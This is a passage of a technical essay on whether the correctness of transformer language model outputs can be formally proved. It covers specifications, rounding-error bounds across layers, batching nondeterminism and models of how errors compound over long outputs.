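# Can the correctness of a transformer language model's output be analysed formally?

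## What would it mean to prove a language model's output correct?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. It can write answers, essays or computer code by adding one piece at a time. Most widely used models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by fitting the formula to a very large number of examples.

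The formula that a transformer language model computes is known. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives essentially all of it in about 50 lines of pseudocode, whereas working software takes thousands. Given the weights and enough time, a person could calculate the model's probabilities for any prompt by hand. But nobody, including the developers, can say in general when the model's answers will be right. Some writers have concluded that nobody can verify the answers either, because they believe no formal model exists of how errors spread through such a system. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what one is trying to prove.

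### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose the prompt is "What is 58264 + 36957? Write just the answer." The right answer is 95221.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. In an example from Baptista, Stuart and Tran's *Large Language Models* (2026), the string abcababc becomes dcddc when d replaces ab, and then ede when e replaces dc. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), by Bie, Dick and colleagues, GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a run of digits into groups of three from the left. So 58264 enters the network as "582" and "64", and the answer, 95221, has to come out as "952" and "21".

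The network replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned during training, and mixes in information about the token's position. These lists, or vectors, then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention carries information between positions. Write hᵢ for the vector at position i. Three matrices of weights turn it into a query Qhᵢ, a key Khᵢ and a value Vhᵢ. The layer multiplies the query at position i with the key at each position j up to and including i, which gives a score:

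sᵢⱼ = (Qhᵢ · Khⱼ) / √d

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The scores become shares that add up to 1, and the shares weight an average of the values:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

attentionᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ Vhⱼ

With only two positions, scores of 2 and 0 would give shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The layer adds the result to hᵢ. In practice, several of these "heads" run in parallel, each with its own matrices. Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between positions, so the model can combine "582" and "369" only through attention.

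The feed-forward part treats each position separately. It computes W₂ · act(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ contain weights, and act is a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Between these operations, normalisation steps keep training stable by rescaling each vector, typically by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their spread.

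After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score zₖ for every token k in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ/τ)

The user sets the temperature τ. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the few most likely tokens. The whole computation, from input sequence to next-token probabilities, is one forward pass.

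To write more than one token, the software uses autoregressive generation. It picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again, until it picks a special end token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "952" has probability 0.95, "21" after it 0.98, and the end token 1, then the model gives the response 95221 with probability 0.931. The probabilities of all complete responses to a prompt make up the model's output distribution. In this example, the choice between "951" and "952" depends on a carry from the last two digits, but the software has to pick that token before it generates those digits.

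Baptista and colleagues observe that no hard constraint stops a model from stating that 2*2=5, however small the probability. Their small example model, a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen-2.5, answered 21385 instead of 21285 for 473 × 45, but got it right once the prompt included worked examples. An exponential is never zero, so in exact arithmetic softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens first, a sampled answer to such a problem can always be wrong, and the remaining question is how likely an error is.

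### Model, specification, proof

Formal verification means proving that a program does what it should. The proof shows that a mathematical model of the program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what counts as a correct or acceptable output.

A tiny case from Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) has all the parts. Write ReLU(z) for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. One small network takes two numbers and computes

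ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The specification is that the output equals the larger of the two inputs. The last two terms always add up to x₂. The first term is x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and zero otherwise, so the total is always the larger input. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs. Bollig then shows a network of the same shape with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to compute something like the maximum, but it is unclear exactly what. Trained networks look like this one but are vastly bigger.

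Proofs also exist for networks that do something more useful. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks, none of them transformers, from plain-language specifications. They certified 12 of the networks as correct on every input in a stated domain. One network performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, which makes 327,680 possible inputs, and testing them all took 4.5 seconds. Another tests the checksum on card numbers. There are 10¹⁶ possible strings, too many to try, so the proof tracks the network's 145 reachable internal states instead. A certificate guarantees nothing outside its domain. For example, a network for shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096, but returns 4,096 for anything longer without indicating an error.

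The choice of mathematical model for the program matters. Textbook networks use real numbers, but chips store each number in a fixed number of bits and round off, so even the order of additions can change the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this problem for most of their networks by proving that every intermediate sum fits the format exactly, so no rounding occurs. That approach does not work for large trained networks. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the machine's operations, and used them to make every verifier they tested give wrong results.

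Soundness and completeness describe how far a verifier can be trusted. A verification method is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it certifies every true property of the kind it handles. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a method that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Achieving both on a large network takes a lot of computing time, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes a trade-off between soundness, completeness and scalability. Soundness also depends on how the program is modelled. A verifier can be sound for a network in real arithmetic but unsound for the same network running on a chip, and Szász and colleagues exploited this gap.

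The specification can also be wrong, even for addition. To grade answers, Bie and colleagues removed commas and took the run of digits closest to the true sum. Under that rule, when the sum is 1234, the response "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passes and "1 234", with a space, fails. The rule is sensible for an experiment, but a proof that a model always satisfies it would not be quite the proof a user wants. Ordinary software has the same problem. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that verification establishes that a program meets its specification but offers little help in judging whether the specification captures what people intended.

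### "The model adds correctly"

This sentence sounds like one claim, but it could be about several different things.

The proof could be about the network as a function from input sequences to probabilities, for example that "952" is the most probable first token for our prompt. It could also be about the output distribution, for example that correct responses have a total probability of at least 0.99. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, addresses risks at this level, partly because sampling can cause two runs of the same evaluation to lead to different conclusions about a model's safety.

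A proof could also be about one particular output. Someone who wants to know whether 95221 is the right sum can add the numbers. That is a valid proof, but it doesn't use the model's weights or show whether the model's next answer will be correct.

Finally, the claim could be about a larger system that contains the model. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool for running code. It usually computed sums with a short Python script, and it did much better than the models without the tool. The remaining errors came from skipping the tool or miscopying its result, so proving the Python correct would not rule them out.

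Claims also differ in range. A guarantee may cover one output, one prompt, every input in some set, or an average over a distribution of inputs. Combining the range with the object gives quite different statements:

| Object | Range | The claim, for addition | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | That output | 95221 is the sum of 58264 and 36957 | Adding the numbers |
| Network, greedy decoding | One prompt | The response to this prompt is 95221 | Running the network on the machine in question |
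| Output distribution | One prompt | A sampled response to this prompt is right with probability at least 0.99 | A bound on the total probability of right responses |
| Network, greedy decoding | Every input in a set | The response is right for every pair of numbers up to five digits | Trying every pair, or an argument from the weights |
| Output distribution | Every input in a set | For each such pair, a sampled response is right with probability at least 0.99 | A bound that holds for every pair |
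| Output distribution | Average over inputs | For a random pair, a sampled response is right with probability at least 0.99 | A bound on the average; testing gives statistical evidence |
| Larger system | Every input in a set | The system never displays a wrong sum | A proof about the checking code around the model |

An average accuracy of 0.99 is a much weaker guarantee than an accuracy of 0.99 on each pair of numbers. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) counts 10 billion distinct questions in five-digit addition, so a model could average 0.99 and still get 100 million of them wrong every time. A guarantee of 0.99 for each pair rules that out, though the model can still sometimes get any pair wrong. An average also depends on the distribution of questions. Baptista and colleagues measure a model's error on a single prompt, then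 average over a chosen distribution of prompts, which defines the class of problems of interest. A user whose sums involve many long carries is drawing from a different distribution from the one in the test, so the test average may not apply to them.

Most of what people know about models and addition comes from accuracy averaged over test questions, which is evidence but doesn't prove them correct. Bie and colleagues drew 100 random pairs for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without the code tool, the accuracy of the 2024 and 2025 models they tested dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew. But even from a perfect score on 100 random questions, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on simple additions for Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, but this result only covers the additions in the test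 set.

Unlike the sum, the question "Was the city right to close the old bridge?" has no agreed specification, so the third column of the table is blank and the claims that depended on it can't be stated. The same problem arises with questions that aren't matters of opinion. Bollig points out that defining mathematically which images show a dog is incredibly hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. People can specify narrower properties, such as that a tiny change to a picture doesn't change its label, or that a loan decision doesn't depend on gender. These properties are useful, but they don't guarantee correct outputs, since a network that labels every picture "cat" satisfies the first one.

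Addition is about as favourable a case as possible, since the specification fits on a line and every weight can be inspected. For five-digit numbers, brute force is conceivable: at a thousand prompts a second, testing all 10 billion pairs would take about four months, for one model and one wording of the question. But there are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers up to twenty digits, far too many to test. Two sentences were enough to link the weights of Bollig's small maximum network to the correctness of its outputs, but we have no usable link of this kind for a trained transformer. Bollig writes that researchers have so far done little work on verifying transformers. An obvious place to look for such a link is inside the forward pass, in how a small error in one layer affects the layers after it.

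## Is there a formal model of how errors spread through a transformer's layers?

The boldest position is that no published work describes how an error in one layer changes the results of later layers, so nobody can say what effect a small inaccuracy will have dozens of layers later. People who hold this position contrast language models with older numerical methods, which come with error guarantees. In *Why Deployed LLMs Are Not Mathematical Models*, Ursuleac (2026) gives the example of finite-element methods, which engineers use to calculate things like the stresses in a beam. The software divides the beam into pieces of width h, and a theorem guarantees that the error is at most a constant times hᵏ, where k depends on the kind of piece. If k is 2, halving the width cuts this limit to a quarter. Ursuleac argues that language models have no such theory, and that nobody has bounded how strongly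 attention magnifies errors or shown that rounding errors stay under control over a hundred layers.

Ursuleac's paper has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, but specialists have made a milder form of the complaint. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) write that there are many experiments on rounding errors in transformers but that theoretical analyses "remain scarce". They provide one that covers all the layers of a forward pass. In their work, "error" means the difference between the number a chip computes and the number exact arithmetic would give.

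### Condition numbers and rounding

The guarantees of classical numerical methods rest on the condition number, which is the relative change in a result divided by the relative change in the input, for the worst possible tiny change. Subtraction can have a very large one:

1.001 − 1 = 0.001

1.002 − 1 = 0.002

The input went up by 0.1% and the result doubled, so the condition number is about 1,000. Squaring, by contrast, has a condition number of 2, because a 1% change in a number changes its square by about 2%.

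Rounding supplies the tiny changes. Numerical analysts model it by assuming that every operation gives the exact result times a factor close to 1:

computed(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

The number u depends on the format. It is about 0.000006% for FP32, a 32-bit format, and about 0.4% for BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models because it saves memory and time.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes a BF16 sum. The numbers are 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that spacing, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is less than half the spacing, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. In FP32,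 both orders give the same result.

For a sum of n terms, the worst-case error is about n·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values. In BF16 the standard version of this bound no longer applies at 256 terms, and a single vector in a large model has thousands of entries. Chips therefore usually keep running totals in a more precise format. The worst case also requires all the rounding errors to go in the same direction. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026), which emulates a small GPT-2 model, analyses a scheme that rounds up or down at random. The errors then partly cancel, so the bound grows with √n, though it holds only with high probability. For 10,000 terms, the factor is 100 instead of 10,000.

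### A bound for the whole forward pass

The bound treats the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer as separate blocks. Each block normalises the running vector at each position, does its computation and adds the result back. Engineers call these running vectors the residual stream. Budzinskiy and colleagues work out two quantities for every block m: the new rounding error that it introduces, Ψₘ, and the largest factor by which it can magnify an error already in the stream, Λₘ. If eₘ is the error after block m, then, ignoring terms of order u²,

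eₘ ≤ Λₘ eₘ₋₁ + Ψₘ

Applying this three times, starting from no error, gives

e₃ ≤ Ψ₃ + Λ₃Ψ₂ + Λ₃Λ₂Ψ₁

and so on to the last block. Every later block can magnify the rounding errors of earlier ones, and the formula adds up all the contributions. It is an error-propagation formula of just the kind that supposedly doesn't exist.

*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) derives Λₘ for attention by following an error separately through the scores, the softmax and the weighted average of the values. The softmax step is harmless because an error in the scores comes out at most half as large in the shares. Errors grow mainly because of large weights and large vectors.

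In Budzinskiy and colleagues' theorem, Λₘ is at most 1 + χ/mᵛ. The 1 is there because the block adds its result to the stream, so any existing error carries through unchanged. The number χ depends mainly on the size of the weights. The division by mᵛ comes from normalisation, which shrinks a long vector and the error in it by the same factor. If the vectors in the stream get longer with depth, later blocks magnify errors less. The exponent v describes how fast the vectors lengthen, from 0 for no growth to 1 for growth in proportion to depth.

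The exponent matters enormously. Suppose a network has 80 blocks and χ is 0.2:

| Growth of the stream | Factor of block m | Largest magnification over 80 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2.2 million |
| With the square root of depth | 1 + 0.2/√m | 25 |
| In proportion to depth | 1 + 0.2/m | 2.6 |

Square-root growth is typical early in training. But χ is much larger than 0.2 in a real model. Budzinskiy and colleagues found that it was far above 1 for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and that the weight terms contributing to it were 30 to 100 times larger in the trained model than in a copy with random weights. If χ were 5, even the most favourable row of the table would give 33 million. They call their bound "practically vacuous" for this model.

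The actual errors were much less severe. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 100 passages of 1,024 tokens, once in its usual FP32 and once in a 64-bit format, whose results they treated as exact. With random weights, the error grew more slowly than exponentially with depth, as the theorem predicts, and more slowly than the bound. With trained weights, it grew exponentially but at a low rate, whereas the theorem had led them to expect a different kind of curve. They think the mismatch comes from their simplifying assumption that all layers have weights of the same size.

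Multiplying the blocks' factors gives such loose bounds because it assumes that each block receives the error it magnifies most. For example, one block might double the first coordinate of a vector and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each can double an error, so the product of their bounds is 4, but together they leave every error unchanged. Real networks presumably contain a lot of this kind of cancellation, which a product of worst cases can't take into account.

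The theorem still gives a testable prediction. Multiplying the last weight matrix of every block by the same number should leave the relative error unchanged, unless it changes how the residual stream grows. This held for the random weights. In the trained model, the stream's behaviour changed somewhere between factors of 2 and 5, and there the error stopped following the rule until it settled again above 5.

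Budzinskiy and colleagues also compared LayerNorm, used in older models, with RMSNorm, used in many newer ones. LayerNorm subtracts the mean before dividing, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction to save computation. The comparison concentrates on vectors with one entry much larger than the rest, because trained models often have them. For errors already in the vector, neither method is always better. In one case, LayerNorm does better on the largest error in the vector but worse on the error of each entry relative to its own size. RMSNorm is safer for new rounding errors, because it always keeps them small relative to each entry. With LayerNorm, the division can magnify the rounding error from the subtraction, and the bound on the error can grow with the square root of the vector's length, a factor of 40 for 1,600 entries.

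Rough bounds can still help in deciding where precision matters. *LAMP* (2026), a follow-up by Budzinskiy and others, describes a method that recomputes more accurately only the results whose rounding errors the next operation would magnify most.

Error bounds also work better when someone has designed the weights. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of recipes for building transformers that carry out known algorithms, includes an error bound for each main component. An appendix of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tracks both inherited and new errors through a layer, so that constructions based on an idealised attention, which attends only to the highest score, also work with softmax and rounding. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026), the bound for a block comes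 directly from its weights and input range, and helps determine how many steps the block needs to reach a target accuracy. In these cases the designer knows which algorithm the weights carry out, and therefore what the right result is, but nobody knows this for a trained language model.

### Changing the input

Small deviations can come from changes in the input as well as from rounding. Researchers usually measure sensitivity to the input with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the difference between two inputs. Unlike a condition number, which measures relative changes around a single input, the Lipschitz constant measures absolute changes over a whole set of inputs.

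*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. For example, suppose each token's vector is a single number and all the weights are 1, so that the query, key and value all equal that number. Three tokens have the values 10, −10 and 0. The third token's query is 0, so all its scores are 0, the three values get equal shares, and the output is 0. If the third token changes to 0.01, its scores become 0.1, −0.1 and 0.0001. The shares shift towards the first token and the output rises to about 0.67, 67 times the change in the input. With 100 and −100 instead of 10 and −10, a tiny change grows by a factor of almost 6,700. Larger values increase this factor without limit.

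Most recent models, though, normalise vectors before attention, which limits their size and so bounds attention's Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, collects several such bounds. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives one of the form C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the weights and the maximum size of the vectors. The paper also covers the masked attention of language models, which ignores later positions. For some inputs the Lipschitz constant does grow like √n, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on length.

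But Budzinskiy and colleagues have a bound that doesn't depend on n. The two results are compatible because they measure change differently. If altering one token shifts the output by the same amount at all n positions, the square root of the summed squares grows like √n, while the largest shift at any one position stays the same. Ursuleac's complaint that nobody had bounded the sensitivity of attention was out of date by 2026.

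Normalisation divides a vector by its length, which magnifies any error in a very short vector, so Budzinskiy and colleagues have to assume a minimum length for the vectors in the residual stream. A Lipschitz constant for the whole network blows up in the same way as the rounding bound if it is computed by multiplying the layers' constants.

Ursuleac also objects that the model's sensitivity to token changes grows without limit as prompts get longer. This is true, because changing one token out of k is a change of only 1/k when measured by the share of tokens that differ, but it can alter the output by a fixed amount however large k is. A correct model has to behave this way, though. Replacing the plus sign in "58264 + 36957" with a minus sign should change the answer completely, however long the surrounding text is. Even a Lipschitz constant of 0 doesn't show that a network is correct, since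 a network that labels every picture "cat" has one. Bounds on sensitivity are more useful for narrower properties, some of which researchers prove with related methods such as bound propagation.

### When rounding changes a token

A rounding error affects the generated text only if it changes a token. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest score, so rounding can't change the choice if the gap between the top two computed scores is more than twice the largest possible error. For example, if those scores are 12.4 and 12.1, and no score is off by more than 0.1, exact arithmetic would give the same token. A rigorous error bound that met this condition would prove that the chip picks the same token as the exact network. The worst-case bounds for trained models are far too large for that, so people measure the errors instead.

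Most of these measurements compare different runs of the same model. Companies process many users' prompts together in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up long sums. Adding numbers in a different order can give a different total, as with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a user who sends the same prompt twice may get different answers because other people's requests changed the batch. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies the varying load from users' requests as the main reason that nearly all language model services are nondeterministic.

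Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. Out of 32,640 predictions, the top token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 (a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision) and never in FP32. The typical disturbance was eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected from a three-bit difference in precision. In another FP16 run, all 62 changes occurred when the gap between the top two scores was below 0.05, meaning the leading token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Only 4.3% of the predictions were that close.

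They also found that testing can easily miss the problem. In BF16, batching made no difference to an instruction-tuned version of the model on sequences of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 altered more than half of the predictions, usually without changing the top token.

Larger models behave similarly. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens across five models, again mostly where the top two tokens had close scores. They therefore recheck only the steps where the scores are close. For Llama-3.1-8B, rechecking 18.56% of the steps made every response in their tests reproducible.

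Even a fraction of a percent can matter, because one changed token alters the input to every later forward pass. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one case, two runs produced the same text until the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first run therefore chose "know" and the second "have", and their answers differed from then on.

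The effect was largest for models that write out long reasoning. On AIME'24, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in BF16, and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, though, so 9 points is fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model varied by about 1 point. The variation matters when comparing two models with similar scores. It also means that a model's answer to a prompt may not be well defined until one specifies the machine and the load.

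Running everything in FP32 largely removes the variation, but it uses more memory and is slower. Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size removes the variation caused by batching. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model to leave a larger gap between the scores of its top two tokens, which cut the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

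### Exact arithmetic and right answers

These remedies make a model's output repeatable, but not necessarily correct. The small Qwen model discussed earlier answered 21385 instead of 21285 for 473 × 45. If the network would also give that answer when computed without rounding, a perfectly precise chip will produce it every time. A rounding error could even correct an answer, by raising the right token's score above that of a wrong token that was slightly ahead.

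Under Ursuleac's criterion, a proper mathematical model must include, among other things, a bound on the distance between the software and some ideal function that shrinks to zero as a parameter h is refined. If the ideal function is the transformer in exact arithmetic and h is the rounding unit u, Budzinskiy and colleagues' theorem has roughly the required form, since halving every rounding unit about halves the bound. The constant is very large, and the theorem doesn't cover the step from scores to a chosen token or some common designs, such as those that send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. Even so, the claim that no formal model of error propagation exists is false for rounding error.

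A narrower version of the claim holds. In finite element analysis, the ideal function solves an equation that describes the beam, so software that closely approximates it gives nearly the right stresses, as long as the equation is right. In the transformer theorem, the ideal function is just whatever the trained weights compute in exact arithmetic. That function might add all numbers correctly or only short ones, and the rounding bound would look the same in both cases. Proving an answer correct would also require a bound on the distance between the exact network and the specification, which the rounding analysis does not provide. The mistakes that users complain about can occur in exact arithmetic too, and during generation a wrong token becomes part of the input for the next one.

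## How do errors accumulate over a long output?

The best-known argument that errors must eventually ruin a long output comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. Suppose each token has the same probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, independently of the other tokens, and nothing later can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

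(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

LeCun presents the formula on a slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture he gave at Harvard. On the same slide, he calls autoregressive language models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) cites an earlier slide with this message from a debate at New York University in March 2023. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He was more careful in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), where he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

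### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its assumptions that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and about every 700 at 0.1%.

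Independence matters less than it seems. Write eₜ for the probability that token t is wrong given that all the earlier ones were right. Then, however the tokens depend on each other,

P(no errors) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) ··· (1 − eₙ)

This is the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. It reduces to LeCun's formula when all the eₜ are equal, so we need to check whether the error rate is constant. If the rate falls fast enough, the product doesn't approach zero. For example, if eₜ = 0.01/t², a model would have a 98% chance of never making an error, however long it wrote.

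Real error rates surely vary. In the answer to 58264 + 36957, the token "952" depends on a carry, while the end token after "95221" is close to automatic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a model on this kind of difference. It has k key tokens with a high error rate and n − k other tokens with a very low one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are always right. The answer is then correct 82% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues, who call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation", cite a finding that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If key tokens always made up 9% of a text, accuracy would still fall exponentially, though more slowly than if every token could be wrong. For accuracy to fall more slowly than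 exponentially, as it does in some of their curves, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the text. They hypothesise that it does but did not measure it.

### Recovering from an error

Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on the specification. If the whole response has to be "21285", a wrong digit cannot be corrected. If only the answer at the end of a chain of thought counts, the model can write 21385, check the multiplication and correct itself.

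A small calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that the text is always either on track or off track. At each token it goes off track with probability a, or comes back with probability b. The probability that it is on track after n tokens is

b/(a + b) + (a/(a + b)) · (1 − a − b)ⁿ

Here are some values when a is 1%:

| Tokens | b = 0 (no recovery) | b = 1% | b = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
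| 10 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 90% |

If any recovery is possible, the probability levels off at b/(a + b) instead of falling to zero. But some errors are probably permanent. If one error in a hundred is permanent, the probability again declines exponentially, but with a half-life roughly a hundred times as long as with no recovery.

I have made no use of data so far, and neither does Miranda's post, which proposes a test without reporting results.

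The test is whether the two-state curve fits success rates better than LeCun's curve does in systems where a checker such as Lean flags a bad step and the model can try again. Some recent theory still leaves out recovery from errors. For example, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never bring an output closer to the reference answer.

### Multiplication in 2023

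LeCun's slide also refers to *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023), which studied compounding errors in tasks with many steps. The paper broke multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem into graphs of small operations. GPT-4 got 59% of the products right for two 3-digit numbers, but only 4% for two 4-digit numbers. Worked examples in the prompt raised the 3-digit score to 92%, while accuracy on much larger problems stayed near zero. Extensive training on a task helped with problems like those in the training data but not with others.

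Dziri and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the errors in each step, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1 exponentially fast as a task grows. The proof is based on those assumptions, not on GPT-4's weights. They concluded that writing out the steps couldn't solve this problem.

Later models can multiply much longer numbers before their accuracy collapses. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) had newer models multiply 7869 by numbers of various lengths. They fitted a curve to the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that writes a long chain of thought. On that curve, accuracy is almost 100% when the other number has four digits and falls to 50% at about 12 digits. Accuracy still declines with length, but Raju and Netrapalli offer a different explanation for the decline.

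### Noise in attention

The model covers a narrow class of tasks. Each task has one right output, uses a small set of symbols, such as digits, and can be solved by a simple algorithm that looks at only a few symbols at each step. Adding long numbers is an example.

The analysis starts with an idealised model, a small transformer that gets every instance of the task right. Theorems on what transformers can compute guarantee that such a model exists, provided it has unlimited precision and can write as many intermediate tokens as it needs. The effective model is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the real language model produces under a given prompt. The analysis assumes that this mapping also comes from a small transformer, with the same design as the idealised one but slightly wrong weights. Unlike rounding errors, these errors in the weights would exist even in exact arithmetic.

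At each step, both models compute a final vector and pick the token closest to it. The difference between the two vectors is the error. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the effective model picks the right token if the error is shorter than a threshold τ, and a wrong one if it is longer. Small errors don't affect the output, because picking a token replaces an approximate vector with an exact symbol. The whole output is therefore right if every error is shorter than τ.

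They also assume that the largest error has components in q directions, where q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that seriously compete with the right one. They assume that each component follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero over all inputs of a given length.

The last assumption is that the spread of these Gaussians is σc, where c measures the length of the task, for example the number of digits. The spread grows with c because attention gives small weights to tokens that should get none, and each of these tokens adds a little error. The total error grows in proportion to c if these errors are all in the same direction, but would grow like √c if they were random.

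The rest is mathematics. The output is right if the squared length of the error is below τ². Dividing by the variance σ²c² gives

accuracy = P(X < q/(rc²)), where r = qσ²/τ²

and X is the sum of the squares of q independent Gaussians with variance 1. The number r measures the noise relative to the threshold. Written with the gamma function Γ and the incomplete gamma function γ, the formula is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

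which also makes sense when q isn't a whole number. For q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The next table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with a constant error rate of 0.46% per step, which gives the same accuracy at c = 100.

| Length c | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
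| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Under the threshold model, accuracy is almost perfect on short tasks and then drops quickly as length increases, but at very large lengths it falls more slowly than an exponential. When x is small, 1 − exp(−x) is about x, so for q = 2 the accuracy approaches 1/(rc²), and doubling the length divides it by four.

In general, accuracy falls like 1/c^q, because the output is correct only if the error lands inside a q-dimensional ball of fixed radius, and the error's typical size in each dimension grows like c. The paper's main text gives an exponent twice as large, which would mean 1/c⁴ for q = 2. This appears to be a mistake, since the expansion in the paper's appendix agrees with 1/c^q.

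### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks. They used about 200,000 prompts in all, usually 200 for each length and model. The tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, multiplication, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed algorithm, and binary addition. For several tasks the prompt gave the algorithm, so the model didn't have to work one out.

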